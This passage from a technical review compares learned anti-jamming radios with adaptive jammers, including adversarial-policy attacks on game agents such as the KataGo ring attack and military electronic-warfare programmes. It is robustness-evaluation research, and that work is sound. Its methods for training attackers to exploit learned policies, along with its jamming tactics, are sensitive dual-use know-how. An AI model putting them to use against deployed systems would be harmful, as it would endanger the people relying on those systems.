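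All three patterns followed fixed schedules that did not respond to the link, and the researchers decided when to switch. An opponent could choose when to switch and might also interfere with the learning. *Catastrophic Learning* (2026) defines six attacks on continual learning that tamper with the training data in one round to hinder learning in later rounds, and tests them in 4,480 simulations of image classification. A radio that learns on the air is exposed to this kind of attack because the jammer produces part of its training data.

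### A jammer that changes channel and threshold

In *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2025) studied a jammer that listens first and transmits only if the power it detects exceeds a threshold. It raises the threshold after jamming to save energy, and lowers it after a slot without jamming to make detection more likely. The link isn't given the thresholds, and its only feedback is whether the previous slot was jammed.

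The simplest version has one channel, and the link uses Q-learning to choose its power. In later versions, the link also chooses a modulation (how many bits each symbol carries) and one of two channels. Dividing the published totals by the 20,000 training episodes gives the average reward per slot.

| What the link chooses | Learning link | Link with fixed settings |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.83 | 0.02 |
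| Power and modulation | 1.85 | 0.60 |
| Power, modulation and channel | 2.19 | 1.11 |

The first row shows theoretical capacity and the other two show throughput before error correction, so the rise from 1.83 to 1.85 means little.

In the one-channel game, the link learned to transmit at a power too low for the jammer to detect. A link programmed with the jammer's rule would always stay just below the lower threshold and average about 1.91, the best possible result. The learning link achieved about 95 percent of that, even counting its early exploration. The fixed link transmitted at full power and was jammed almost all the time.

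Every 5,000 episodes, the researchers doubled or halved the strength at which the jammer received the link's signal. Each time the strength doubled, the jamming rate jumped and the reward fell. The link then reduced its power, and both measures recovered within what the researchers call a small number of episodes. They plot the jamming rates but don't report the numerical values.

With two channels, the jammer stays where it is with probability 0.8 after a successful strike and moves with probability 0.8 otherwise. A hit means the link was on the jammer's channel, and a miss means it was on the other one, so in both cases the jammer next strikes the link's last channel 80 percent of the time, as long as it detects every transmission on its own channel. A link that alternated between the two channels would therefore avoid the jammer in four slots out of five.

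The learning link could not learn this, because its table records whether it was jammed but not which channel it used. That information allows only four fixed rules for choosing between two channels, and none avoids the jammer in more than half of the slots. A link with a slightly longer memory could probably get a higher reward than 2.19.

This jammer reacts according to a fixed rule, as does the one in the group's later work on swarms. In *Coordinated Anti-Jamming Resilience in Swarm Networks via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Abolhassani, Erpek and colleagues (2025) trained ten links to share channels while avoiding a similar jammer. When channels were plentiful, the links performed almost as well as a planner with perfect information. They can also keep learning in the field by sending summaries of their experience to a server, which retrains their neural networks and sends back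 new weights. If those messages travel over the jammed network, an attack could slow the adaptation meant to counter it.

### Learning faster than the jammer

Zhang, Wu and Hu (2025), in *Fast Adaptive Anti-Jamming Channel Access via Deep Q Learning*, tested a link against a jammer that uses deep reinforcement learning. The link chooses one of ten channels every 10 milliseconds. The jammer attacks three neighbouring channels at a time and overhears acknowledgements to find out whether it succeeded. A second jammer sweeps across the band at a constant speed.

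An ordinary deep Q-network learns from one reward per hop, for the channel it used. Zhang and colleagues also trained theirs to predict the power on every channel during the next hop. The receiver senses the whole band, so each hop provides ten measurements to learn from. The two tasks share the first layers of the network. To choose a channel, the link divides each channel's estimated value by the power predicted there and picks the highest result. Unlike minimax-Q, this method doesn't require identifying the jammer's action.

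The method needed up to 70 percent fewer training episodes than a deep Q-network without prediction. Its throughput was about 10 percent higher than that of a radio trained to play the equilibrium.

In those tests, the link updated its policy ten times as often as the jammer. Further tests varied how often the jammer updated. The link's throughput reached about 95 percent of the maximum against a jammer that never updated, and about 70 percent against one that updated as often as the link.

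The paper does not calculate the value of the game, which would help to interpret these figures. The sweep crosses the band in four hops, so if it starts in step with them, it touches three channels per hop and leaves seven clear. The link can always find three of these that are too far apart for one attack to cover two of them. By choosing among the three at random, it gets through at least two thirds of the time. Three attacks are enough to cover all seven channels, so the jammer can choose among those attacks at random and hold the link to two thirds, which is therefore the value of the game.

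When both sides learned at the same speed, the link therefore did little better than it could have guaranteed without learning about the jammer. Nearly all the advantage beyond that came from the jammer learning more slowly. Zhang and colleagues describe 70 percent as much higher than their equilibrium radio's result, which suggests that this radio had not reached the equilibrium.

The link trained its predictions on only the latest 256 hops (about 2.6 seconds) and its value estimates on only the latest 1,000 (about 10 seconds), because older data described how the jammer used to behave. With such a short memory, the link forgets how to counter old behaviour, so a jammer can benefit from switching back to it. A longer memory would preserve those skills but make the link's predictions about the current jammer less accurate.

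### A jammer that counts hops

The drone link in *Deep Q-Network Based Resilient Drone Communication* communicated successfully in 96.3 to 97.3 percent of 1,500 slots, depending on the strength of the jamming. In one passage, the paper's first-order Markov jammer follows a fixed rule, moving to the link's previous channel with probability 0.8. In the algorithm described later, the jammer instead learns in a very simple way. It counts how often the link has hopped from each channel to each other one, then jams the channel that has most often followed the current one.

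It also learns slowly, because 16 channels allow 256 possible hops and 1,500 slots provide an average of only about six observations of each. It gives old observations as much weight as new ones, a weakness it shares with the 2014 jammer that averaged over its whole past.

The link must have been exploiting the jammer's predictions, although the paper concludes that it learned to hop uniformly at random. A uniformly random link on 16 channels would get through 93.75 percent of the time, whatever the jammer did. This link did better than that overall, and much better later on. The success rates published during training are running totals, and they imply that the jammer hit only 2 of 600 transmissions between slots 800 and 1,400.

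The paper cites the link's almost equal use of all 16 channels as evidence of randomness, but a predictable sequence could also use them equally. A jammer that tracked the last two or three channels might find a pattern that this one missed, and the paper acknowledges testing only the simplest kind of Markov jammer.

### Recognising a strategy without a label

A link must detect that the jammer has changed before it can reuse an old defence or learn a new one. Aissou and colleagues built a detector that classifies jamming by known strategy and adds a new class when the strategy is unfamiliar.

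The receiver measures the energy on 64 channels over 100 time slots, which gives a frame of 6,400 numbers. A neural network condenses each frame into a short list of numbers, the coordinates of a point, and is trained to place frames of the same kind close together. The network can relate any part of the frame to any other, which helps it recognise patterns that extend across many channels and slots.

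Before deployment, the detector trains on labelled examples of normal traffic and of sequential, random and reactive jamming. Each class has a centre μ, which is the average of its points, and a radius λ, which is the largest distance from μ to any frame of that class in a separate validation set.

When a new frame arrives, the detector makes two altered copies, called views. One is shifted in time and the other has added noise, and neither change should alter what kind of jamming it is. For each view z, the detector finds the nearest centre μ and applies the test

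‖z − μ‖ ≤ λ

If the test fails, the view fits no known class. Suppose, to simplify, that points lie on a line and the nearest class has its centre at 2.0 and a radius of 1.0.

| Positions of the two views | What the detector does |
|---|---|
| 2.4 and 2.6 | Assigns the frame to the class and moves the centre slightly towards 2.5 |
| 2.9 and 3.1 | Leaves the classes unchanged because the views disagree |
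| 5.0 and 5.4 | Opens a new class with its centre at 5.2 and a radius of 0.2 |

Requiring both views to agree prevents one ambiguous frame from creating a class. The detector doesn't need the number of new strategies in advance.

Aissou and colleagues write that the detector works without retraining, meaning that nobody has to take it offline and train it on a new labelled dataset. Its weights still change at every step, as it learns to classify a sample of the original labelled frames correctly, give both views of a new frame the same label, and keep each class compact. Replaying the labelled frames protects the original classes from catastrophic forgetting. A class discovered in the field has no labelled frames to replay, so it depends on a stored centre that may become outdated as the network changes.

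New classes also start with a very small radius, half the distance between the two views. The published rule for enlarging a radius has no effect, because the detector applies it only to frames whose views both already lie within the radius. One new strategy could therefore split into many classes unless training brings its frames closer together. The paper reports how often the detector detected the new strategies, but not how many classes it created for them.

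### Whether the two sides evolved together

The test opponent is the same team's Q-learning jammer, which has to infer whether the receiver has detected it. Its reward is the share of packets lost minus a penalty for each inferred detection.

| Comparison | Baseline | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Jammer's attack efficacy | LinUCB, a bandit algorithm that takes the situation into account | 33% |
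| Jammer's stealth | The same bandit jammer | 67% |
| Detection probability | A detector that labels all unfamiliar jamming "unknown" | 20% |

The detector caught the new jamming with a probability of 0.86 to 0.92, depending on signal conditions, compared with 0.68 to 0.76 for its baseline. The 20 percent gain is therefore relative, equal to about 16 percentage points. The stealth figure is based on the jammer's inferences about whether it had been detected, so it may differ from how often the receiver actually detected it. The paper does not report a false alarm rate, which matters because a detector that reacts to anything unfamiliar can also react to changes in ordinary traffic.

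In *Co-Evolving Zero-Day Jamming*, the researchers trained three jammers from different random starting points and treated each finished policy as one fixed strategy. The detector then adapted to these fixed opponents. The paper reports no further round in which a jammer trained against the adapted detector, although its title suggests that the two sides trained in alternation.

Such a round could have changed the result. The jammer's average reward was negative against the new detector and positive against the baseline, so further training would likely have pushed it to try other policies.

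### The race between speeds

How much adaptation is worth depends on two lengths of time: L, the number of slots the link needs to adapt, and D, the number of slots for which the jammer stays the same. Suppose the link's success rate is u₀ until it has adapted and u₁ afterwards. Its average is

u₁ − (u₁ − u₀) · L/D

as long as L is smaller than D. Otherwise the jammer changes before the link catches up, and the average stays at u₀. The table assumes success rates of 40 and 95 percent and shows the effect of learning 70 percent faster.

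| Slots before the jammer changes | Average if the link needs 30,000 slots | Average if it needs 9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40.0% | 45.5% |
| 100,000 | 78.5% | 90.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 93.4% | 94.5% |

Faster learning helps most when the time the defence needs to learn is similar to the time between the jammer's changes. Even a slow learner does well if the jammer changes very rarely, while a fast learner may still be too slow if it changes constantly.

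The published experiments lie at very different points on this scale.

| Study | Opponent | How long it stayed the same | What the defender needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davaslioglu and colleagues | Fixed schedules | Hundreds of epochs | About three epochs for the sweep, with the fastest algorithm |
| Sagduyu and colleagues | Fixed rule that reacts | Rule never changed; signal strength changed every million slots | A few 200-slot episodes after each change |
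| Zhang and colleagues | Learning jammer | Ten of the link's updates | Up to 70% fewer episodes than a deep Q-network |
| *Deep Q-Network Based Resilient Drone Communication* | Jammer that counts hops | Updated its counts after every hop | About 600 hops |
| Abdolkhani and Hamouda | Learning jammer | Learned throughout training | About 30,000 slots |
| Aissou and colleagues | Three finished policies | Throughout the test | One 100-slot frame to open a class |

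The link in the second row recovered quickly from each change, but only after long training. Its exploration rate took about 4,600 episodes, or 920,000 slots, to fall to its minimum. The device that Abdolkhani and Hamouda simulated uses one-second slots, so its 30,000 slots would take more than eight hours. The 2026 radar learned its opponent's unchanging rule in one or two seconds.

Recognising a change can take a single frame, while learning a response usually takes thousands of slots. A link that stores the responses it has learned and can identify the right one therefore has a much smaller L against a familiar jammer. It can also start from related experience when the jammer is unfamiliar. *Agent-Based Anti-Jamming Techniques for UAV Communications in Adversarial Environments* (2025) surveys two ways for drones to use earlier experience. Transfer learning begins with knowledge from an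 earlier task, and meta-learning trains a system on many tasks so that it can adapt to a new one from little data.

A link also needs a way to determine how much of what it learns in one situation to apply in others. *Model-Adaptive and Risk-Constrained Frequency Hopping Against Predictive Jammers* (Chen and Zhou, 2026) combines two learners. One fits a single formula to all conditions, which takes little data but can be wrong. The other fits a separate formula to each set of conditions, which is more accurate but takes longer. A third algorithm shifts weight between them according to their results. When conditions switched in a way the radio could observe, the combination achieved 95.5 percent of the gain from using separate formulas. In a test where separate formulas did harm, the combination avoided 77.7 percent of that harm.

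Their radio can also limit its risk of being hit. Suppose a jammer will strike one of four channels, the first with probability 0.7 and the others with probability 0.1 each. A link that uses the first channel 70 percent of the time is hit in 52 percent of slots. To keep the risk at 25 percent, the method reduces use of the first channel to 25 percent of slots and otherwise changes the policy as little as possible. But Chen and Zhou give the radio the jammer's probabilities for the current slot, and the jammer commits to its targets before the radio sets its policy. A real link would have to estimate those probabilities, and the estimates would lag behind a jammer that kept changing.

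Besides learning faster, a link can reduce the loss by playing its equilibrium policy until it has adapted, which raises u₀. In the game against the sweeping and learning jammers, this would guarantee a success rate of about two thirds no matter how often the learning jammer changed, as long as the link could still predict the sweep.

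## Attacks on strong game-playing policies, and what they imply for radios

Hardly any of the learned radios and radars described so far were tested against an opponent trained to beat the finished policy. Researchers who study games have run this test repeatedly since 2019, even on a program that plays far better than any human, and they report the resources many of the attacks required. Their results are therefore the best measurements of how well a strong learned policy performs against an opponent trying to exploit it.

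### A runner that falls over by itself

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked policies for simulated robots. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Another team had trained the robots by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, less than 3 percent as many. The new blocker could observe the runner's actions but had no access to the network that produced them.

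The new blocker won 86 percent of games, compared with 47 percent for the original one. It lay on the ground in contorted positions and never stood up, yet the runner fell over without touching it.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed value. This blinded runner won 99 percent of games against the new blocker, although it did worse than before against the original, so the attack worked through what the runner saw. A blocker that lay motionless or moved at random won less than 1 percent of games, which shows that unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough. The new blocker had learned the particular unfamiliar positions that made this runner fall.

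Gleave and colleagues suspected that a policy is easier to attack when its opponent controls more of what the policy observes. In a sumo game, the attack was much less effective between four-legged robots, whose joint positions take 15 numbers to describe, than between humanoids, whose joint positions take 24. This result only weakly supports their hypothesis, because the two bodies also differ in how easily they fall over.

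Retraining the runner against the new blocker cut that blocker's win rate from 87 percent to about 10 percent. The researchers then froze the retrained runner and trained another blocker against it, which lay down where the runner would trip over it and won at least as often as the first blocker had.

### Beating KataGo without playing well

The robots were not especially skilled, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learned by self-play and combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. It plays better when it examines more positions per move, a number known as visits.

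The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. Their program used that network to predict KataGo's replies while it searched for moves. The program started from random weights, so it trained first against early versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it began to win.

The first attack took 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo and won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game when the scoring rules favoured the attacker. After Wang and colleagues added a rule against premature passing, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

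Repeating the training against the patched KataGo produced a different attack. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then captures it. It won 97 percent of games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, where a move can take over an hour, it still won 72 percent of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. Training the attacker took 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo.

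Both attackers beat KataGo but lose to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo, so the players cannot be ranked by strength. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring attack from the game records and beat KataGo even after giving it a head start of nine stones.

### Three defences, each attacked again

KataGo's developer responded by starting some self-play games, at first 0.08 percent of them, from positions typical of the ring attack. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024) then trained new attackers against this defence and two defences of their own.

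One of their defences alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and so might have difficulty assessing large rings. For this test, the researchers trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly. The table includes two results from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the project by FAR.AI, the research institute behind it.

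| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | Induces KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
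| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the final attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by an attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is superhuman from about 64 visits, so all the KataGo rows describe a superhuman program. None of the defences held, but the nine rounds did increase the training needed for a successful attack. The separate attacker needed less than 5 percent of the defended program's training budget to win at 512 visits, but made almost no progress at 4,096. The final attacker of the series often won at 65,536 visits, but had used 26 percent of that budget.

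After each round, KataGo beat the attacker it had just trained against in more than 95 percent of games at moderate search levels. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so most of the defender's effort goes into finding the next attack rather than stopping a known one. A human would find the successive rings similar and equally easy to defend against, but training KataGo against one did not reliably protect it against the next.

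Two events in 2026 suggest that the strongest human still needs a handicap to beat a top Go program in ordinary play, while someone who knows the program's weakness can win even after giving it a handicap. In July the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin had a head start of two stones and that most experts had still expected KataGo to win. A month later the former world champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can beat the best programs by deliberately playing messy, foolish-looking moves, even after giving the program nine stones, according to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His remark is not a controlled test, but it agrees with what the Go expert on Wang's team had done.

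The same back-and-forth appears outside board games. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes eight generations in which AI coding agents wrote attacks on the software of a simulated car and a simulated humanoid, and defences against those attacks. By the fifth and sixth generations, attacks were shifting towards the new defence, and some kept breaking it. Each robot had only one run, so the pattern may not be typical.

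### Why a strong policy can be easy to exploit

Let u(j) be a policy's average result against opponent j, and μ(j) the share of its training games played against that opponent. Training raises

average strength = sum over opponents j of μ(j) · u(j)

while an attacker looks for

worst case = the smallest u(j) over all possible opponents

An opponent that never appears in training has μ(j) = 0, so the policy can lose every game against it without changing the average. In self-play, the opponents are recent versions of the policy itself, which tend to avoid the same situations and misjudge the same positions.

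Suppose a policy always makes a losing mistake in a certain kind of position, but such positions arise in only one self-play game in 100,000. Correcting the mistake would raise the win rate in training by at most 0.001 percentage points, so the training signal for correcting it is very weak. An attacker that can steer 97 percent of its games into such positions will win at least that share of its games.

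The convergence theorem for fictitious play doesn't rule this out, because neural networks only approximate the exact best responses that the theorem assumes. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely cause of KataGo's weakness, since the vision transformer had it too, but they have not confirmed this by training a strong Go program without self-play.

Matches between trained policies can also fail to reveal the problem. Rudolph and colleagues call such comparisons unsatisfactory because the results can be cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors, and because researchers have not agreed on a common set of opponents.

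### Which opponents to train against

A defender who wants to close these gaps must decide which attackers to train against. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) compared three training schedules on two simulated wind turbines, one behind the other. A controller learns to angle the turbines so that the front one's wake disturbs the rear one less. Its reward is the power gained over a baseline in which both turbines face the wind. An adversary falsifies the controller's sensor readings within fixed limits, such as 10 degrees for wind direction, and receives the opposite reward.

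In the first schedule, called an arms race, each new controller trains only against the latest adversary. In the second, it trains against all earlier adversaries and random sensor noise, each drawn with equal probability. In the third, the controller and adversary learn at the same time.

The researchers picked the best controller from each schedule, added one trained only on random noise, and ran all four against the strongest adversaries. The arms-race controller held up best, with a gain of 7.9 percent over the baseline in its worst case. In their worst cases, the controller trained on noise had a loss of 39 percent and one of the others had a loss of 32 percent.

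This result supports the arms race less than it seems to. The winning controller was the seventh in its series, and others in the series were much worse. The sixth no longer handled random noise well, and the ninth no longer handled accurate readings well. Adversaries in the arms race also mostly beat the controllers they had trained against. So the 7.9 percent is the worst result against a few selected adversaries, and a new one trained against the winner might do far more damage. Quick and colleagues warn that the results will almost certainly differ with other random seeds.

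Another 2026 experiment favours keeping old opponents. Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a team of simulated drones to catch another drone that was learning to escape. Each side played half of its training games against the latest opponent and half against a pool of earlier ones, chosen with a weight of

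(1 − x)²

where x is the learner's score against that opponent, from 0 to 1. If a learner scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 against three old opponents, it meets the hardest of them in about 76 percent of the games against the pool and the easiest in 1 percent. Gavin and Bronz found that this made the policies more robust.

The weighting could explain why a pool helped the drones and not the turbines, though no one has tested this. The turbine training chose adversaries with equal probability, so in the ninth round a controller met the newest one in only about a tenth of its episodes, while the drones met theirs in at least half. The drone schedule looks safer for a radio, since a jammer can return to an old pattern as easily as it can invent a new one.

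The turbine study also included a conventional controller that calculates its settings from a simulation. Several adversaries reduced its gain to almost nothing, but none could push it far below the baseline, because the researchers had limited how far false readings could turn the turbines. That guarantee was built into the design, so it did not depend on anticipating particular attacks.

### How much of this applies to radio

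Jammers have the access that these attacks require. Someone who captures a radio can run its policy as many times as they like, which Wang and colleagues did with KataGo. Someone who only overhears a radio can train a copy from its observed choices, as the radar that misled a jammer's neural network did. A copy is less useful than the original for training an attack. The ring attacker, trained against KataGo, won only 6.1 percent of games against the Go program Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo without further training. But an attacker can continue training on the real target, and the human expert won knowing only the idea behind the attack.

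Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a policy and then freeze it, so that later learning can't introduce new faults. If every radio of a given type carries the same frozen policy, an attack that works on one works on all.

The first argument against transfer to radios is that choosing among a few channels is a tiny problem next to Go. Its simplest versions have exact equilibrium solutions, which no jammer can exploit however long it trains. Rudolph and colleagues explain that a policy for a small game has to be precise in a few situations that recur constantly, while a policy for a large game has to be good in a vast number of situations that training never reached. KataGo has the large-game problem. Both players in Go see the whole board, so a perfect player would not need to randomise, and KataGo loses because it misjudges certain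 positions, not because it is predictable.

A radio can also buy insurance that Go does not offer. Suppose a link uses its equilibrium policy in a random fraction ε of slots and a neural network's choice in the rest. If a jammed slot earns nothing and has no later effect, then whatever the jammer knows about the network,

average payoff ≥ ε · (value of the game)

With ten equal channels, the value of the game is 0.9. A deterministic network that scores 0.97 against the current jammer could score 0 against one that has learned to predict it. Choosing channels at random in half the slots lowers the average against the current jammer to 0.935 but raises the guaranteed minimum to 0.45. Randomising is riskier in Go, where a single random move can lose the game.

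Here the network gains only 0.07 over choosing at random, which is hardly worth the risk. The gain can be larger when there are few channels or their quality varies, but then choosing at random to guard against attack gives up more performance.

The argument from size is weaker when a radio's decisions depend on a long record of observations. The radio that faced a learning jammer in 2020 chose among 16 channels using its last 16 choices and whether each had succeeded. With 32 possibilities per slot, there are 32¹⁶, or about 10²⁴, possible histories. At most 500,000 of them could appear in training. Most of the others would never occur without interference, but a jammer can choose which slots fail and so produce histories that were absent from the radio's training, much as the blocker did by lying down.

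Randomising also protects only the choice that is random. A link that picks its channel at random may still use a neural network to set its power, choose its data rate or detect jamming, and a jammer can look for inputs that mislead those networks. The guarantee above does not hold when one bad decision affects many later slots, for example by losing a control channel, because the payoff is then no longer a simple sum over slots.

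Radio policies that choose channels from little information and with real randomness are therefore probably harder to exploit than KataGo. Policies that choose deterministically from detailed observations may be easier to exploit, because their choices can be both predictable and wrong. Which description fits a particular radio has to be measured.

### Testing with a newly trained attacker

The Go studies suggest a way to measure a defence's robustness. The evaluator freezes the finished defence, trains new attackers against it with a stated budget, and reports the defence's worst result.

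If the radio keeps learning during use, freezing its weights would mean testing a different radio. The evaluator can instead fix the learning algorithm and the radio's starting weights, let the radio learn during each simulated engagement, and reset it before the next. The attacker can then practise against the same radio as often as the budget allows.

An attack's measured success depends on the attacker's training budget, so it is better to report how the damage grows with the budget than to give a single figure. An evaluator who stopped at 5 percent of the defence's training compute would have found the nine-round KataGo nearly secure at high search levels, but an attacker with 26 percent won 42 percent of games. The 2020 radio trained for 500,000 slots, so the 3 percent that sufficed against the robots would be 15,000 slots, and the 14 percent used for the ring attack would be 70,000.

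One training run is seldom enough to find a policy's serious weaknesses. If each run has a 30 percent chance of finding a given weakness, a single run misses it 70 percent of the time, while ten independent runs all miss it about 3 percent of the time. Varying the attackers' starting points can also help. Tseng and colleagues started some attackers from an early version that did not yet use the ring, and one of these learned to make KataGo give away stones. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a supplementary method called MADRID, which uses less computation and searches directly for game situations in which a policy fails, without training an attacker.

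Picking the worst of many noisy results exaggerates the damage, so the evaluator should run the most harmful attacker again in new games and report the result of those games. Rudolph and colleagues took a similar precaution when comparing algorithms. They chose the best settings in one set of runs, then ran those settings again with new random seeds to get the scores they published.

Where the value of the game is known, the evaluator should report it alongside the worst result.

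The imitation defence, which kept its radio at 90 percent in 2020, has not been tested this way. Such a test would take little computation by current standards. Twenty new jammers, each trained for 500,000 slots, would need 10 million slots in total. Gleave and colleagues trained each of their robot attackers for twice that many steps, in about eight hours on four processor cores.

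## Field use, testing and two kinds of unpredictability

Armed forces have tested jammers that learn, but public accounts of those tests are far less detailed than published simulations. These accounts describe aims, contracts and demonstrations, but rarely give a success rate.

### Two American programmes

In 2010, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, began a programme called Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare, or BLADE. It targeted radios that adjust automatically when interference degrades their signal. These ranged from battlefield radios to mobile phones that set off improvised bombs, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AI and machine learning take center stage in electronic warfare* (2025).

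Engineers normally developed a countermeasure to a new radio by hand in a laboratory. DARPA's programme summary, *BLADE*, describes a plan to move this work into the field. The jammer would detect and characterise an unfamiliar radio, devise a way to jam it, and assess from changes in the radio's behaviour whether the jamming was working.

*Lockheed Martin wins $13.4 million deal for counter-adaptive-EW artificial intelligence* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2014) reports the contract for ground and flight tests. In the flight tests, a small modified aircraft carried BLADE over a government test site, where the system sensed and jammed military radios, mobile phones and specialised datalinks. Lockheed Martin said that BLADE countered such threats "in minutes, not months" (*Lockheed Martin Demonstrates Adaptive Communications Jamming*, RF Globalnet, 2016), but its statement gives no success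 rates. The statement also calls the test radios adaptive without specifying whether they learned or followed a fixed rule, so the flights are not evidence about a contest between two learners.

DARPA's second programme, Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC), applied the idea to radar. An aircraft's jammer traditionally identifies an enemy radar and looks up a stored response, which engineers may have taken years to develop. This method fails against a digital radar whose software lets it behave in ways nobody has recorded. DARPA describes the goal as a jammer that would isolate an unknown radar's signal from other hostile, friendly and neutral signals, infer the threat, generate a countermeasure and observe how the radar reacted.

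The contractor BAE Systems ran thousands of tests with real electronic warfare hardware connected to radar simulators, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to develop advanced electronic warfare (EW)* (2016). In BAE Systems' *DARPA extends cognitive electronic warfare development contract*, the company's programme manager says the system adapted successfully to advanced threats in a closed loop, in which the jammer received feedback on its own actions. The next step was to test it against the most advanced American radars. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) lists open-air tests and a handover to the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps only as plans.

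The Navy continued the work with a later order, worth $58.9 million, to add adaptive countermeasures to the jammer on the F/A-18 fighter, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Leidos to develop electronic warfare (EW) adaptive radar countermeasures software*. In December 2025, fifteen years after BLADE began, the same magazine wrote that some learning systems had reached testing and evaluation, but that full integration and operational use had not happened.

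The public record is incomplete, however. The budget document that lists $19.5 million for ARC in 2017 also lists $78.3 million for classified work, with no description. That work may or may not have included electronic warfare.

### What hardware experiments add

The experiment described by Jayaweera, in which a learning radio faced a learning jammer over the air, is still unusual. Most researchers who use real radios test only part of the contest. *Jam Sessions* (Zhang, Melodia and colleagues, 2019), for example, studies links whose transmitter and receiver have several antennas.

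The jammer in this study can spread noise over a whole data packet, attack the acknowledgement that follows, or attack the pilot, a sequence of known symbols that the receiver uses to estimate how the channel has distorted the signal. The researchers derive which target takes the least energy to attack under different conditions, then give these results to a Q-learning jammer as hints about which actions to try first. The jammer's Q-table has 120 actions and 8 states, one for each combination of two routes and four data formats. Its reward is the number of packets lost minus a penalty for the energy used.

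In simulation, the jammer with hints settled on good actions sooner and collected more reward than one without them. The transmitter followed a fixed rule for changing its route and data format when throughput was poor, so only the jammer was learning.

The experiment with the five real radios tested the theory behind the hints, not the learning jammer. Instead of transmitting jamming, the researchers added it in software to the signals the radios had received, which gave them better control over its energy. They also emulated the packet acknowledgements because their computers were too slow to send them in time.

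In the hardware tests, as predicted, the pilot was a good target when it was short and a poor one when it was long. But the change happened at a different length than the theory predicted. The theory assumes that the receiver estimates the channel with almost no error, which was not true on real radios. A jammer that relied on the prediction would have started its search in the wrong place. It could have corrected the mistake by learning, but the simulation did not include the time this would have taken.

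Real equipment also offers far more choices than any of these studies included. According to Haigh, a modern radio or radar has more than 1,000 controllable settings. Even with only two values each, 1,000 settings would allow about 10³⁰¹ combinations. *Jam Sessions* had 120 actions, and the radar that learned with regret guarantees in 2026 had 81 patterns.

### Adaptation in Ukraine

The largest contest of this kind is taking place in Ukraine. MacDonald and Nikolaienko (2026) report in the Wall Street Journal article *The Silent Electronic Battleground Shaping the Future of Warfare* that both sides jump between frequencies to jam and avoid each other, and are "increasingly using AI to do that". The phrase could refer to a machine that revises its own rule during a flight, software that helps an operator find a clear frequency, or a trained network that never changes in use.

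In the cases that reporters describe in detail, people do the adapting. For *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, Laichter and Moroziuk (2026) visited a Ukrainian unit whose soldiers have to identify unfamiliar signals, experiment with countermeasures and share what works with other units. The soldiers found, for example, that some Russian drones turn back towards the last place where they had a stable signal when they are jammed, and fly forward again when the jamming stops. By switching the jammer on and off, the soldiers can keep such a drone circling until it runs out of fuel.

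The drone reacts to jamming by a fixed rule, which the soldiers exploited without machine learning. They also exploited a command that made drones disconnect from their operators, but this worked only for a time. The analyst Thomas Withington told Laichter and Moroziuk that any advantage is temporary.

A better policy can't compensate for every change an opponent makes. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Russia is giving its drones bigger antennas to beat Ukrainian jamming* that Russia has fitted its Shahed attack drones with larger antennas to resist jamming, and that Ukraine now needs roughly twice as many jammers to stop each one. If a jammer is too weak against the new antenna, choosing better among its existing options won't make up the difference.

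The US Air Force is trying to speed up reprogramming by human engineers. Its 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing collects data from aircraft, engineers at a base in Florida work out a response, and the wing sends the update back. The Air Force once updated its B-52s and F-15s every quarter. The wing's commander, Colonel Josh Koslov, told reporters he wants to complete an update in three hours, a goal he called a "moonshot" (Demarest, 2023, *Spectrum Warfare Wing's Koslov eyes fast retooling for 'wicked threats'*).

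| Who or what changes the rule | Time needed | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force engineers, old schedule | Three months | Past practice |
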